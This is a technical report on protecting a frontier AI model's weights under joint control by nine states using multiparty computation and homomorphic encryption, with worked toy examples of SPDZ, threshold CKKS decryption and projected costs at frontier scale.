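MPC protocols differ in how many dishonest parties they tolerate. Honest-majority protocols stay secure only if fewer than half of the parties are corrupt. De Viti, Anand and colleagues (2025) write in *SoK*, a comparison of general-purpose protocols, that this assumption usually leads to fewer rounds and less computation. But with nine parties, an honest-majority protocol tolerates at most four corrupt ones, while the 6-of-9 rule requires that even five colluding states learn nothing.

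The same conflict appears in Shamir's scheme, which many honest-majority protocols use. Each party can multiply its own shares of two secrets, and the results lie on the product of the two curves. In a 2-of-3 scheme, both curves are straight lines. Their product is a parabola, which the three parties' points are just enough to determine. In a 6-of-9 scheme, both curves have degree five, so their product has degree ten and takes 11 points to determine, but the nine states have only nine points. *Combining Shamir & Additive Secret Sharing to Improve Efficiency of SMC Primitives* (2023) gives the general requirement as 2*t* − 1 parties for a threshold of *t*.

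Lowering the threshold to five would help only if all nine states took part in every multiplication, because the product would have degree eight and nine points would be needed to determine it. Any one state could then stop the model by not taking part, although any five could pool their shares and recover the weights. For the six consenting states to multiply among themselves in this way, the curves could have a degree of at most two, so any three states could recover the weights.

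The same conflict arises with other numbers. If a quorum is just large enough to run the model, and a group one state smaller must learn nothing, the protocol must stay secure even when all but one of the states running it are corrupt. Such protocols are called dishonest-majority protocols.

The nine states can still store the weights as 6-of-9 Shamir shares. When six of them agree to run the model, each multiplies its share by its coefficient λᵢ, which the enclave also uses to combine partial decryptions. The results are additive shares because they add up to the secret, and the states can compute them without exchanging messages. In the earlier 2-of-3 example, with the secret 42, the holders of 57 and 87 multiply by 3/2 and −1/2 to get 37 and 5 modulo 97, which add up to 42.

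### SPDZ and its authentication codes

The best-known family of dishonest-majority protocols is SPDZ, which uses additive shares and Beaver triples and withstands malicious behavior by all but one of the parties. If six custodians run the model, five who cheat together cannot learn the weights or get a false result accepted, except with negligible probability.

A malicious custodian could try to change a result by announcing a false share. To detect this, SPDZ attaches a message authentication code to every secret number. The custodians hold shares of a secret key α that none of them knows and, for every secret *y*, shares of its code α*y*.

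In the multiplication example, the product *y* = 35 is held as 30 and 5. If α is 10, the code is 350, which leaves 59 after division by 97. If Custodian 2 announces 6 instead of 5, the product appears to be 36. The correct code for 36 would be 360, which leaves 69, but the custodians' shares still add up to 59. To hide the lie, Custodian 2 would have to raise its share of the code by exactly α, which it doesn't know and has one chance in 97 of guessing. Real systems use much larger numbers. With the modulus that Xue and colleagues use, 2⁶¹ − 1, the chance is about one in 2 × 10¹⁸.

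The custodians can check the code without revealing α. Each custodian multiplies its share of α by the announced product, subtracts its share of the code, and commits to the result before anyone reveals their result. If the product is right, the results add up to zero.

The codes work well with a prime modulus such as 97. Ordinary computer arithmetic is modulo 2⁶⁴, which isn't prime. A cheater can then add 2⁶³ to a number, which changes the code by α × 2⁶³. That change is zero modulo 2⁶⁴ whenever α is even, so the cheat succeeds half the time. De Viti and colleagues describe a remedy that makes all the numbers longer. A prime modulus would probably suit the nine states better, because converting Shamir shares also involves fractions such as 1/2, which don't exist modulo 2⁶⁴. However, it makes rounding harder. According to Wang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and High-Accuracy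 Private CNN Inference with Helper-Assisted Malicious Security*, rounding requires a computationally demanding division with a prime modulus but only a simple shift of bits with a power of two.

SPDZ also removes the dealer. The parties make the triples together before any question arrives, using either homomorphic encryption or oblivious transfer, a protocol in which a receiver obtains one of two messages without the sender learning which. Keller, Pastro and Rotaru (2017) compared the two in *Overdrive* and found encryption faster in many respects. A malicious party might corrupt the triples, so the parties sacrifice some of them, opening them to check that *c* equals *ab*.

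*Collaborative CP-NIZKs* (2024) reports that each operation takes twice as long with codes as without, because the parties have to update each number's code along with the number. The codes also double storage. At eight bytes per share, each custodian would need 8 TB for its shares of the weights and another 8 TB for the codes.

Researchers also have less experience with this kind of protocol for language models. Das and colleagues reviewed 62 systems for running transformers privately and found that most of the evidence concerns two semi-honest parties. De Viti and colleagues tested general protocols with up to eight parties, but on basic operations such as sorting and matrix multiplication. They note that widely used software is efficient mainly for two or three parties. A six-party system that protects a model's weights against malicious states would combine well-understood parts in a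 way that researchers have rarely tried.

### How one custodian can halt the model

If a check fails or a message doesn't arrive, the honest custodians stop the computation. Cryptographers call this security with abort. Any one of the six custodians can therefore halt the model by sending a false share or switching off its machines. De Viti and colleagues note that no protocol can guarantee an answer when a majority may be dishonest.

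For joint control, this weakness is also the purpose of the system. Each forward pass needs six custodians to take part live, so a state that withdraws consent stops the model at once, even mid-sentence, without waiting for a permit to expire or relying on an enclave to erase anything. The other five keep their shares and the masked weights *E*, but these reveal nothing about the weights. The system therefore meets Martic and colleagues' strict standard of consent to every pass through the model.

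However, a single state can't keep the model stopped. One of the three states outside the group can take its place, and the new six can continue once they have converted their Shamir shares and prepared new triples. Stopping the model permanently still takes four states.

The custodians can also refuse particular uses of the weights. Inference, further training and export are different computations, and each custodian uses its own software to control which of them it joins. If five states tried to retrain the model during an approved inference run, the sixth would not send the messages that training requires. Custodians would find it harder to judge individual questions, because users would normally submit them in shares that no custodian can read.

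As with expiring permits, a network failure can stop the service for everyone. Here a single state could also cause repeated failures on purpose and blame its equipment. Some protocols can identify at least one cheater when they abort. *Robust and Verifiable MPC with Applications to Linear Machine Learning Inference* (Wang, Dani and colleagues, 2025) presents a protocol that identifies the cheater and also continues without a restart. The nine states would want to identify cheaters but would have to be careful about continuing without them. If five custodians could carry on without the sixth, then five could run the model, so the group should continue only after another consenting state has joined.

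## Homomorphic encryption under a jointly held key

Homomorphic encryption (HE) would let the host run the model by itself on weights it can't read. The host stores the weights encrypted and computes with them without decrypting them. The answer is also encrypted, and the custodians jointly hold the only decryption key. They do nothing while the model runs, but six of them must help decrypt an answer before anyone can read it. They can generate the key in pieces, as they would for threshold release to an enclave, so that nobody ever knows all of it.

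As with MPC, most research on HE aims to hide a user's question from a company that can read its own model. *EncFormer* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical arrangement, in which the client holds the key and the server holds a readable model. In the nine-state project, the weights are the secret. Even if the host can read the question, every number after the first layer depends on the weights and has to stay encrypted. The host therefore has to multiply encrypted numbers by each other, which takes more computation than multiplying them by readable weights.

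### Computing with CKKS

CKKS is the scheme researchers use most for neural networks. It works with fractional numbers and gives slightly inexact results, which neural networks usually tolerate.

A toy version with single numbers shows the principle. Let the secret key be *s* = 42, do all arithmetic modulo one million, and let the weight be 7. CKKS first multiplies the weight by a scale Δ, here 1,000, and adds a little random noise, say 2, which gives 7,002. It then picks a random number *a* = 123,457 and computes

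*b* = 7,002 − 123,457 × 42, which leaves 821,808.

The encrypted weight, or ciphertext, is the pair (*b*, *a*). The key holder computes *b* + *as* = 7,002 and divides by 1,000 to get 7.002. The noise remains in the answer, so CKKS is approximate.

The noise also keeps the key secret. In the real scheme, *a*, *b* and *s* are polynomials with *N* coefficients, where *N* is often 65,536. Without noise, anyone who knew what one ciphertext contained could find the key by solving linear equations, but nobody knows an efficient way to find it when the noise is present.

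One such ciphertext has *N*/2 = 32,768 slots, each holding one number. The host can add or multiply two ciphertexts slot by slot, and it can rotate the numbers from slot to slot. This is enough to multiply a matrix by a list. Take a matrix with the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the list (5, 6). The host multiplies (5, 6) by the diagonal (1, 4), multiplies the rotated list (6, 5) by the remaining entries (2, 3), and adds the results:

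(5, 24) + (12, 15) = (17, 39).

To add ciphertexts, the host just adds their parts. Multiplying them produces a term with *s*², so the host needs an evaluation key to turn the result back into an ordinary pair. This key is made from the secret key but is safe to publish. Rotations need evaluation keys too, and the custodians have to produce all of these keys jointly.

Multiplication also increases the scale and the noise. If one ciphertext contains 7,002 and another 5,001, their product contains 35,017,002, at a scale of one million. The host restores the scale by dividing by 1,000, a step called rescaling, which leaves 35,017, representing 35.017. The errors of 0.002 and 0.001 have become an error of 0.017. Rescaling also shrinks the modulus by the same factor. With a modulus of 1,000 bits and 40 bits per rescaling, the host can do at most about 25 multiplications in sequence.

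The large modulus makes the encrypted model very big. A ciphertext has two polynomials of 65,536 coefficients, so at 1,000 bits per coefficient it takes up 16 MB, or 500 bytes per number. The nine states' 1 TB model would grow to about 500 TB. Storing the weights with a smaller modulus would reduce the size, as would putting two numbers in each slot, which Zhu and colleagues show how to do. Noise accumulates in the data passing through the model but not in the stored weights, because the host multiplies with a copy of the encrypted weights each time.

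### Refreshing a ciphertext

A transformer with 100 layers needs far more than 25 successive multiplications. When the modulus is nearly used up, the host has to refresh the data by bootstrapping, which restores a large modulus without decrypting anything.

In the toy example, the host starts by treating the ciphertext as if its modulus were one billion. Under the larger modulus, *b* + *as* no longer wraps around at one million, so it comes to

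821,808 + 5,185,194 = 6,007,002.

The host now has to remove the extra six million without seeing the number. It uses a sine wave that repeats every million, so the extra six million doesn't affect the result. Near zero the wave is almost a straight line, so with suitable scaling it turns 6,007,002 into about 7,000, close to the original 7,002. CKKS can't compute a sine directly, so the host approximates it with a polynomial.

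Bootstrapping itself uses many multiplications, so the time one bootstrapping takes means little without knowing how many multiplications it leaves available and how many slots it refreshes.

### Why softmax and normalization become polynomials

CKKS can only add, multiply and rotate, so every calculation has to be expressed as a polynomial. Matrix products are already polynomials, but the exponentials and division in softmax and the reciprocal square root in normalization are not.

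One polynomial substitute for the exponential *e*ˣ is (1 + *x*/128)¹²⁸, which takes seven squarings. It gives 0.048 for *x* = −3, close to the true 0.050, but more than 10¹⁶ for *x* = −300, where the true value is practically zero. The usual remedy, finding the largest score first, takes a lot of computation under CKKS because each comparison needs its own long polynomial. Developers can instead train the model so that its scores stay within a known range.

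For the reciprocal of the square root of *d*, the host can start from a guess *y* and repeatedly replace it with

*y*(3 − *dy*²)/2.

If *d* is 4, a guess of 0.4 becomes 0.472 and then 0.498, approaching the correct 0.5. A guess of 1 becomes −0.5, which has the wrong sign, and stays at that value. The host can't see *d* to choose a better guess, so here too the developers have to know the range in advance. Each repetition uses at least two multiplications in sequence. Das and colleagues find that this reciprocal uses the most depth of any step under HE, whereas GELU, which needs a lot of communication under MPC, is a fairly short polynomial.

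Compilers can now do much of this conversion automatically. *Updates on HEIR, the homomorphic encryption compiler project* (Kun, 2026) describes Google's compiler, which turns trained models into programs that run on encrypted data. Kun works on the compiler. HEIR's four published examples are small models, so they aren't evidence that the method works at frontier scale.

### Decrypting an answer together

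Suppose the host has computed an encrypted answer (*b*, *a*). Each custodian *i* holds *s*ᵢ, a Shamir share of the key *s*, with a threshold of 6 of 9. The members then decrypt it as follows:

1. The host sends *a* to six custodians, along with a list of the six.
2. Each custodian multiplies its share by its coefficient λᵢ and by *a*, adds fresh random noise *e*ᵢ, and returns the partial decryption *d*ᵢ = λᵢ*s*ᵢ*a* + *e*ᵢ.
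3. The recipient adds the six replies to *b*:

   *b* + *d*₁ + … + *d*₆ = Δ*m* + *e* + (*e*₁ + … + *e*₆),

   where *m* is the answer and *e* is the noise already in the ciphertext.
4. The recipient divides by Δ and gets *m* with a small error.

The custodians have to know the group in advance because λᵢ depends on who is in it, and applying λᵢ afterwards would multiply the noise as well. If one custodian drops out, the others have to reply again for a new group.

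The custodians have to encrypt these replies too, because anyone who gathers them all can finish the decryption (*Computing Blindfolded on Data Homomorphically Encrypted under Multiple Keys*, 2020). *HE-OFT* (2026), a system for fine-tuning models on private data, uses a related procedure in which the key holders' replies convert the result to encryption under a different key. The nine states could use the recipient's own key as that key, so that only the recipient could read the answer.

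### Why the custodians add noise

Without the added noise, one reply would reveal a custodian's share. In the toy example, two custodians who must both take part could hold shares of 600,030 and 400,012, which add up to 42 modulo one million. Their replies for the encrypted weight would be 903,710 and 281,484. Anyone who saw 903,710 could divide it by *a* = 123,457, modulo one million, and recover 600,030.

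The result can reveal the whole key even if the individual replies are hidden. A recipient who learns that *b* + *as* is exactly 7,002 can subtract *b*, divide by *a* and get the key, 42. An exact encryption scheme would round the noise away before releasing the answer, but CKKS leaves it in. If the custodians add noise of 11 and −4, the recipient gets 7,009, and the division no longer gives the key. With numbers this small, the recipient could try every possible error, but a real ciphertext has thousands of coefficients, each with separate noise.

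Smudging, also called flooding, means adding noise to decryption outputs to protect the secret key. *Verified Pythagorean Composition for Adaptive Cryptographic Games* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof that adding fresh, sufficiently wide noise to every released result protects approximate schemes. *Investigating Privacy Attacks in the Gray-Box Setting to Enhance Collaborative Learning Schemes* (2024) notes that protecting the key shares requires more noise than protecting the combined result.

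Published advice differs on how much noise to add in practice. *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (2026) follows guidelines that set the variance of the added noise to 2^κ times the variance of the ciphertext noise, where κ is the desired security level. For κ = 128, the typical error grows by a factor of 2⁶⁴, so the numbers need about 64 more bits to keep the same precision. *A Critical Look into Threshold Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (2026) repeats a warning that high-variance noise is likely to damage CKKS results severely.

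*HE-OFT* adds too little noise. Its software uses eight times the noise of a fresh ciphertext, a value taken from the encryption library's own tests. With ten key holders, an attacker could recover the key with about 500,000 repeated queries, which a busy AI service could answer in a day. The number of queries needed grows with the square of the noise, so raising the noise to 2²⁵ would put the attack out of reach. This would still leave 20 bits of precision, or about six decimal digits, which is probably enough to choose the next word of an answer.

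### Consent at the output

The custodians control only decryption. The host can run the encrypted model on any question, as often as it likes, and can try to retrain it, but it can't read the results unless six custodians help or the key leaks. If four states withdraw, the host can't read any further answers, and nobody has to rely on an enclave to erase the weights.

The custodians can control a language model's output token by token, because the model produces one token at a time and needs each token to compute the next. Choosing the token under encryption would require many comparisons, so it is simpler for the custodians to help decrypt the token scores after every forward pass. They could then stop an answer halfway through. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the scores fill four ciphertexts. If the modulus has shrunk to 100 bits by then, each custodian receives and returns about 3.3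 MB per token.

However, the key that decrypts an answer also decrypts the weights. Six custodians could apply the same procedure to the 500 TB of encrypted weights and recover the whole model. Members therefore can't make a quorum technically able to release answers without also making it able to export the model. A second key for answers wouldn't help, because the host would need a conversion key to re-encrypt answers under it, and could use that conversion key on the weights too.

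### A host that sends false ciphertexts

A custodian sees only random-looking numbers, so it can't tell an encrypted answer from an encrypted piece of the model. The host could send 32,768 encrypted weights per decryption request, label them as scores, and recover the entire 1 TB model in about 31 million requests.

The host could also obtain the key with a single request. In the toy example, it makes up a ciphertext with *b* = 0 and *a* = 1,000. The custodians compute 1,000 × 42, add their noise of 7, divide by 1,000 and release 42.007, which rounds to the secret key. The noise doesn't hide the key, because the host has multiplied the key by a number much larger than the noise. To disguise the request, the host could add 1,000 to the *a* of a genuine ciphertext that contains 7. The result would be about 49, and subtracting 7 gives 42. In real CKKS, one such request reveals every coefficient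 of the key, and the host could then decrypt all the weights, which it already has in encrypted form on its disks.

The security proofs for added noise don't cover this attack, because they assume that every ciphertext comes from honest encryption and computation, as it would with a semi-honest host. If the host may be malicious, custodians must verify every ciphertext before they reply, since replying to a single bad one could expose the model.

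The custodians could check the host's result by repeating the computation. HE calculations on given ciphertexts are deterministic, so a custodian with its own copy of the encrypted weights should get a bit-for-bit identical result, and can refuse to reply if it doesn't. A custodian that relied on another party's check would be trusting that party not to collude with the host. If the host is one of the six custodians, the other five would each have to run the model too, and the project would pay for six runs instead of one. A cryptographic proof of correct computation could replace the repeated runs but would itself require a lot of computation. An enclave could also attest that the host ran the right program, but a host that broke the enclave could then get the key.

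### Compared with multiparty computation

Finding the largest of 1,024 attention scores takes 30 rounds under MPC, so a 100-layer model would need 3,000 rounds per token for that step alone. With HE, the custodians exchange messages once per token. As Das and colleagues note, this makes HE much less sensitive to slow connections, such as those between nine capitals.

| | MPC with six custodians | HE under a 6-of-9 key |
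|---|---|---|
| Who runs the model | All six together | The host alone, if the others trust it to follow the protocol |
| When custodians must be online | Throughout each forward pass | Once per token, to decrypt the scores |
| What each custodian sends per token | Tens of megabytes for the matrix products, plus the nonlinear steps | About 3.3 MB |
| What the host stores | One share of the weights | All the weights, encrypted |
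| Whether the host can cheat undetected | No, if the protocol uses authentication codes | Yes, unless others repeat or verify the computation |

The estimate for MPC assumes layers with 10,000 numbers per token and leaves out the one-time exchange of masked weights.

### Hybrids

HE handles matrix products fairly well but nonlinear steps badly, so several systems use HE for the matrix products and MPC for the nonlinear steps. In Zhu and colleagues' system, the server computes matrix products on encrypted data, and the client and server then jointly compute softmax, GELU and normalization.

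To pass a number from HE to MPC, the server adds a random mask to the ciphertext before the client decrypts it. If the number is 7 and the mask is 50, the client sees and keeps 57. The server keeps −50, so the two hold additive shares of 7. After the nonlinear step, they encrypt the shares again and add them. The new ciphertext has its full modulus back, so the system doesn't need bootstrapping. It also doesn't need polynomial substitutes, which stay accurate only within a fixed range.

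Zhu and colleagues report that on BERT-base their hybrid ran 1.9 times as fast as one system that used only HE and 3.5 times as fast as another. It also cut the data sent during inference by a factor of 1.4 to 30.4 compared with three earlier hybrids. But the server can read the weights, one client holds the whole key, and both parties are assumed to be semi-honest. A version for the nine states would need encrypted weights, six key holders and protection against malicious parties, so it may not achieve the same speed-ups.

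Threshold CKKS also allows a lighter hybrid called distributed bootstrapping, described in *Investigating Privacy Attacks in the Gray-Box Setting to Enhance Collaborative Learning Schemes*. The key holders jointly decrypt a masked value and then add an encryption of the negative mask with a full-sized modulus. This replaces the long sine calculation with a short exchange. In either hybrid, the custodians have to be online many times per forward pass, which removes the main convenience of HE but also lets them stop the model partway through a token.

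### Accelerator chips

On current processors and GPUs, homomorphic encryption can take thousands or tens of thousands of times longer than ordinary computation, according to IEEE Spectrum, as quoted in Slashdot's *Intel Demos Chip To Compute With Encrypted Data*. Several groups are therefore designing chips for it.

Heracles is the most substantial chip for homomorphic encryption (HE) that Intel has shown publicly. Tom's Hardware's *Intel's Heracles chip computes fully-encrypted data without decrypting it* reports that, by Intel's own measurements, Heracles ran seven basic HE operations between 1,074 and 5,547 times as fast as a 24-core Xeon processor. Root.cz's *Intel předvedl čip pro výpočty se šifrovanými daty* reports that in a live demonstration at a chip conference in early 2026, Heracles checked an encrypted ballot in 14 microseconds, while a Xeon took 15 milliseconds. That speedup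 of about 1,070 times is at the low end of Intel's range.

Heracles is further from practical AI than the comparison with a Xeon suggests. If HE slows a Xeon by a factor of 10,000, encrypted work on Heracles would run two to nine times slower than unencrypted work on the Xeon. But developers run large models on GPUs, which are far faster than a Xeon at matrix arithmetic. Heracles also has 48 GB of memory, so holding 500 TB of encrypted weights would take more than 10,000 chips.

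*WHET* (2026) compares a proposed accelerator with HE software on NVIDIA's B200, a more useful baseline. It reports speed-ups of 12.2 to 15.3 times and CKKS bootstrapping in 0.915 milliseconds, with nine levels left for further multiplications. These results are for a design, so they are weaker evidence than Intel's measurements. Software is also improving. *TUTTI* (2026) claims CKKS bootstrapping in under 3 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. Niobium, an American company, hired the chip designer SemiFive to develop an HE accelerator for Samsung's 8-nanometer process. The contract is worth about $6.9 million, according to Evertiq's *SemiFive secures design win with Niobium for FHE accelerator* (2026). The announcement gives no measured speed.

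### How long the encryption has to last

The host holds a complete encrypted copy of the model, so a future break in CKKS would expose it even if the custodians had stopped cooperating years earlier. The custodians could create a new key, but the host could keep the old ciphertexts.

CKKS relies on lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions on which certain problems appear very hard to solve. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that in theory speeds up attacks on some lattices with extra algebraic structure. The company said the result has no practical consequences for today's security systems but lowers its long-term confidence in structured lattices (statement reproduced in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption*, 2026). Three independent researchers told NPR that the attack was completely impractical (*Anthropic has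 found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026).

CKKS uses this kind of structure. According to CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Wants New Cryptography After Anthropic's Lattice Papers*, the Ethereum co-founder thinks the result affects CKKS but not GSW, a much less efficient HE scheme based on unstructured lattices. In Design & Reuse's *Did Anthropic break PQC?*, Thomas Espitau of the cryptography company PQShield explains that the algorithm gains an advantage only when the polynomials become astronomically large. He estimates that attacking two standard encryption and signature schemes, whose polynomials have 256 coefficients, would take well over 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. CKKS polynomials often have 65,536 coefficients. That is far from astronomical, but larger polynomials favor the attack, so the custodians should ask for a separate estimate for CKKS.

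Anthropic recommends combining encryption schemes so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the data. The nine states could add a second layer of encryption to stored copies of the weights, but the host has to compute directly on the CKKS ciphertexts, so it needs a copy without that layer.

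## What cryptographic computation costs at frontier scale

MPC and HE keep the weights unreadable throughout the computation, but published systems are far too slow for a frontier model. A 405-billion-parameter model, less than half the size of the nine states' model, would take between about six minutes and a day to generate one token. Training would probably take centuries. These figures are extrapolations, because nobody has published a fully protected run of a model near that size.

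### The largest models so far

Das and colleagues recorded the largest model that each of their 62 systems had run under protection. The record rose from 0.34 billion parameters in 2022, with a system called Iron, to 7 billion in 2023 with PUMA and 13 billion in 2024 with SIGMA. No system has exceeded that since. In the papers from 2025 and 2026, the dense models (those that use all their weights for every token) had only 7 or 8 billion parameters. Unprotected models had reached about a trillion parameters by 2025. The nine states' model is 77 times as large as the one SIGMA ran.

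Two newer results look bigger. CryptoMoE ran a mixture-of-experts model with 16.4 billion parameters, but the model uses only about 2.8 billion for each token. Private systems of this kind must also hide which experts they use, because the choice depends on the user's question. FLUTE ran a 70-billion-parameter model by encrypting only part of the computation, and Das and colleagues leave it out of the record because its protection is weaker. For joint control, partial encryption would be acceptable only if the unencrypted part revealed nothing useful about the weights.

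The fastest system is hard to identify because the published results were rarely measured under the same conditions. Das and colleagues compared all 1,891 pairs of the 62 papers on eight conditions, including the type of adversary, the type of model and the network, and only one pair, NEXUS and Euston, matched on all eight. They matched because one team had reimplemented the other's system, and the two papers still differ in whether they count the user's preprocessing time. Better cryptography contributed to the reported gains in 49 of the 62 papers, but it was never the only cause, because those papers also changed the model, the hardware or the way they measured performance.

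### Projections for larger models

To estimate costs at production scale, Das and colleagues collected 256 published measurements from 20 systems. They fitted a curve to each system separately, in the form

cost ∝ *P*ᵝ,

where *P* is the number of parameters and β describes how quickly the cost grows. If β is 1, doubling the model doubles the cost.

SIGMA reports results for several models with 0.124 billion to 13 billion parameters, so Das and colleagues could estimate β from the data. When they fitted the curve without the 13-billion-parameter model, it predicted that model's running time to within 7.7%. For systems with only one large result, they took β from theory. Varying it between 0.8 and 1.2 changed the projections but not their order of magnitude.

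| System | Conditions | Time per token at 7 to 13 billion | Projected at 70 billion | Projected at 405 billion | Data per token at 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA | Two servers and a dealer, GPUs, online phase only | 23 to 38 seconds | 115 seconds | 384 seconds | 188 GB |
| PUMA | Three servers, fast local network | 164 seconds | 27 minutes | 2.6 hours | 119 GB |
| BumbleBee | Two parties, HE combined with MPC, no GPUs | 14 minutes | 2.3 hours | 13 hours | 43 GB |
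| NEXUS, single query | HE, four GPUs | 28 minutes | 4 hours | 23 hours | Not given |
| NEXUS, 32 queries together | HE, four GPUs | 52 seconds | 7.6 minutes | 44 minutes | Not given |

An unprotected 70-billion-parameter model takes tens of milliseconds per token, so Das and colleagues put the overhead at three to five orders of magnitude. They count one forward pass as one token. For PUMA, they use the time for the second token of an answer, which excludes prompt processing.

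The projections go well beyond the data. A 70-billion-parameter model is five times as large as the largest one measured, and a 405-billion-parameter model is 31 times as large. Das and colleagues point out that such curves cannot predict what happens if a bigger model runs out of memory or needs different encryption settings.

SIGMA's projections are probably optimistic. Its two projected times imply a β of about 0.69, but the arithmetic in the matrix products grows in direct proportion to the number of weights, which corresponds to a β of 1. The lower value might arise because small models often leave a GPU partly idle, but a large model would keep it busy. If SIGMA's 38 seconds at 13 billion parameters grew in direct proportion, a token at 405 billion would take about 20 minutes instead of 6.4. For the nine states' trillion parameters, a token would take 49 minutes under direct proportion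 and 12 minutes with SIGMA's implied β.

### Preprocessing, bandwidth and batching

SIGMA's reported times exclude the time its dealer needs to prepare and deliver one-time keys. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the keys for one query total about 1.4 TB and take 20 minutes to send over a local network at 9.4 gigabits per second. The computation itself takes less than two minutes. The servers could stockpile keys, but one day of continuous operation would use about a petabyte (1,000 TB) of them to produce about 750 tokens, or a little over 500 words.

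Other systems need less preparation but still have to move a lot of data. For the MPC and hybrid systems in the table, Das and colleagues project 18 to 58 GB per token at 70 billion parameters. At 100 megabits per second, sending that much data takes 24 to 77 minutes per token, however fast the chips are. At 10 gigabits per second, 58 GB takes 46 seconds. Governments could afford faster connections, so bandwidth is a serious expense but probably not a permanent obstacle.

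HE sends little data but depends heavily on batching. NEXUS's figure of 7.6 minutes per token at 70 billion parameters is the total time for a batch of 32 queries divided by 32, so each user still waits about four hours for the next token. Batching would make a busy service cheaper to run but would not shorten that wait.

### Progress in 2026

Ma and colleagues improved on SIGMA with FuseFSS, a compiler that generates faster protocols for the nonlinear steps and for rounding. It ran 1.24 to 1.50 times as fast as SIGMA on small models of the BERT and GPT families, but only 1.05 to 1.22 times as fast on LLaMA models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. FuseFSS does not speed up the matrix products, which probably take a larger share of the time in the LLaMA models. For a 64-token pass through LLaMA-7B, it cut the time from 10.9 to 8.9 seconds and the size of the one-time keys from 146 to 134 GB.

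Zhu and colleagues compare EncFormer, their hybrid of HE and MPC, directly with unprotected inference. BERT-base, with about 110 million parameters, takes 4.5 milliseconds on one A100 GPU without protection and 2.1 minutes with it on a fast local network, a slowdown they put at roughly 30,000 times. Over a 100-megabit-per-second connection with an 80-millisecond round-trip time, the protected run takes 8.9 minutes, about 120,000 times as long as the unprotected one. They measured the computation time but calculated the network delays from the amount of data sent and the number of communication rounds.

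### From two servers to six states

Most of these systems solve an easier problem than joint control. Of the 62 in the audit, 55 assume semi-honest parties and only four withstand malicious ones. Forty-three have two parties, or a client and a server. Forty-nine protect both the user's question and the weights, but often, as in EncFormer, the weights are hidden from the user but not from the company running the server.

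Hiding the weights from the host as well makes HE slower. In Zhu and colleagues' benchmark of the PhantomFHE library, multiplying a ciphertext by unencrypted numbers took 0.36 milliseconds, while multiplying two ciphertexts took 2.65 milliseconds, about seven times as long. A whole matrix product would slow down by less, because it also needs rotations, which took 2.3 milliseconds each.

Adding parties slows MPC down even without a network between them. Seo and colleagues ran a small image classifier with about one million parameters on a single laptop that simulated all the parties. The classifier took 0.5 milliseconds unprotected, 0.47 seconds with two parties and 3.3 seconds with five, which is about 6,500 times as slow as the unprotected run. Seo and colleagues attribute the growth to the extra arithmetic needed to manage more shares, and say that the laptop had enough capacity to run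 the parties in parallel. The number of messages also grows with the number of parties. If every party sends its share directly to every other, opening a number takes two messages with two parties and 30 with six.

Using authentication codes to guard against malicious custodians roughly doubles the work again. SIGMA's times also don't indicate how long six custodians would need to prepare Beaver triples without a dealer. There is too little evidence from large transformers to reliably estimate the total.

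Distance may be the hardest problem to solve. Seo and colleagues also ran ResNet-18, a larger image classifier, with three parties on small rented cloud machines:

| Location of the three parties | Round-trip time | Time for one image |
|---|---|---|
| One data-center zone in Stockholm | 0.2 ms | 6.2 seconds |
| London, Paris and Stockholm | 6 to 32 ms | 44 seconds |
| Seoul and Stockholm | About 250 ms | 310 seconds |
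| South Africa, Sweden and South Korea | 170 to 295 ms | 366 seconds |

Bandwidth also fell with distance, from 4.9 gigabits per second within Stockholm to less than 0.2 between continents, so longer round trips were not the only cause of the slowdown. But round trips alone would make a large language model very slow.

Ma and colleagues project total time as the sum of computation time, data transfer time, and the number of rounds multiplied by the round-trip time, so the number of rounds can be roughly calculated from their timings. For BERT-base on a network with a 0.5-millisecond round-trip time, they give a total of 3.36 seconds, including 1.02 seconds of computation and 1.78 seconds of data transfer. The remaining 0.56 seconds correspond to about 1,115 rounds, and their figures for a slower network give almost the same number. BERT-base has 12 layers, so each takes about 93 rounds. The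 timings for the 24-layer BERT-large also work out at 93 rounds per layer.

A model with 100 layers would then need 9,300 rounds per token. With the round-trip time between Seoul and Stockholm, the custodians would spend

9,300 × 0.25 seconds = 2,325 seconds, or 39 minutes,

waiting for messages before the next token appeared. Faster chips wouldn't shorten this wait. The custodians could work on other users' questions in the meantime, which would improve the total output but not the speed of any one answer. A protocol for six possibly malicious parties would probably take more rounds, because the compact keys that SIGMA and FuseFSS rely on work only between two parties.

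Moving the machines closer together would make the computation much faster. Within one data center, 9,300 rounds take about two seconds, but the host state could then seize all six shares. The same rounds take five minutes with round trips of 32 milliseconds, the longest in the London, Paris and Stockholm test. But that would require six suitable members near one another, and Forethought's nine founders are spread over North America, Europe, East Asia and the Pacific.

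These figures give a rough estimate for the nine states. Computing one token with a trillion-parameter model would take 12 minutes, authentication codes would double that, and waiting would add 39 minutes. The total is about an hour per token, so a 500-word answer would take about a month. This estimate is optimistic because it leaves out the preparation of triples and the extra work for four more parties, and it starts from SIGMA's most favorable projection.

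Homomorphic encryption (HE) avoids most of this waiting, but NEXUS would take 23 hours per token at 405 billion parameters, not counting the time for any custodian to repeat or verify the host's computation.

### Training

The audit covers only inference, and there is much less evidence on training. Orca (2024), which Ma and colleagues cite, uses function secret sharing for both training and inference on GPUs. Most published demonstrations of training under MPC or HE either use small image classifiers or adapt an existing language model by training a small add-on. None comes close to training a frontier model from scratch, so the resources this would require have to be estimated from inference.

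Under FuseFSS, a forward pass of LLaMA-7B on two GPUs took 5.57 seconds for 16 tokens and 8.93 seconds for 64, so each extra token added about 70 milliseconds. Training also needs a backward pass, which takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. If the cryptography slowed both passes equally, each training token would take about 210 milliseconds on the two GPUs, or about 2.4 tokens per second for each GPU.

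Unprotected training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, or 42 billion for a model of this size. A GPU that sustained 200 trillion operations per second, a plausible rate for current hardware, would process about 4,800 tokens per second. Protected training would therefore be about 2,000 times slower. This crude estimate assumes favorable conditions, with two semi-honest servers side by side and a trusted dealer.

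Even a thousandfold overhead would rule out frontier training. A run that takes 90 days without protection would take

90 × 1,000 = 90,000 days, or about 246 years.

At 2,000 times, it would take almost 500 years, and at EncFormer's 30,000 times, about 7,400 years.

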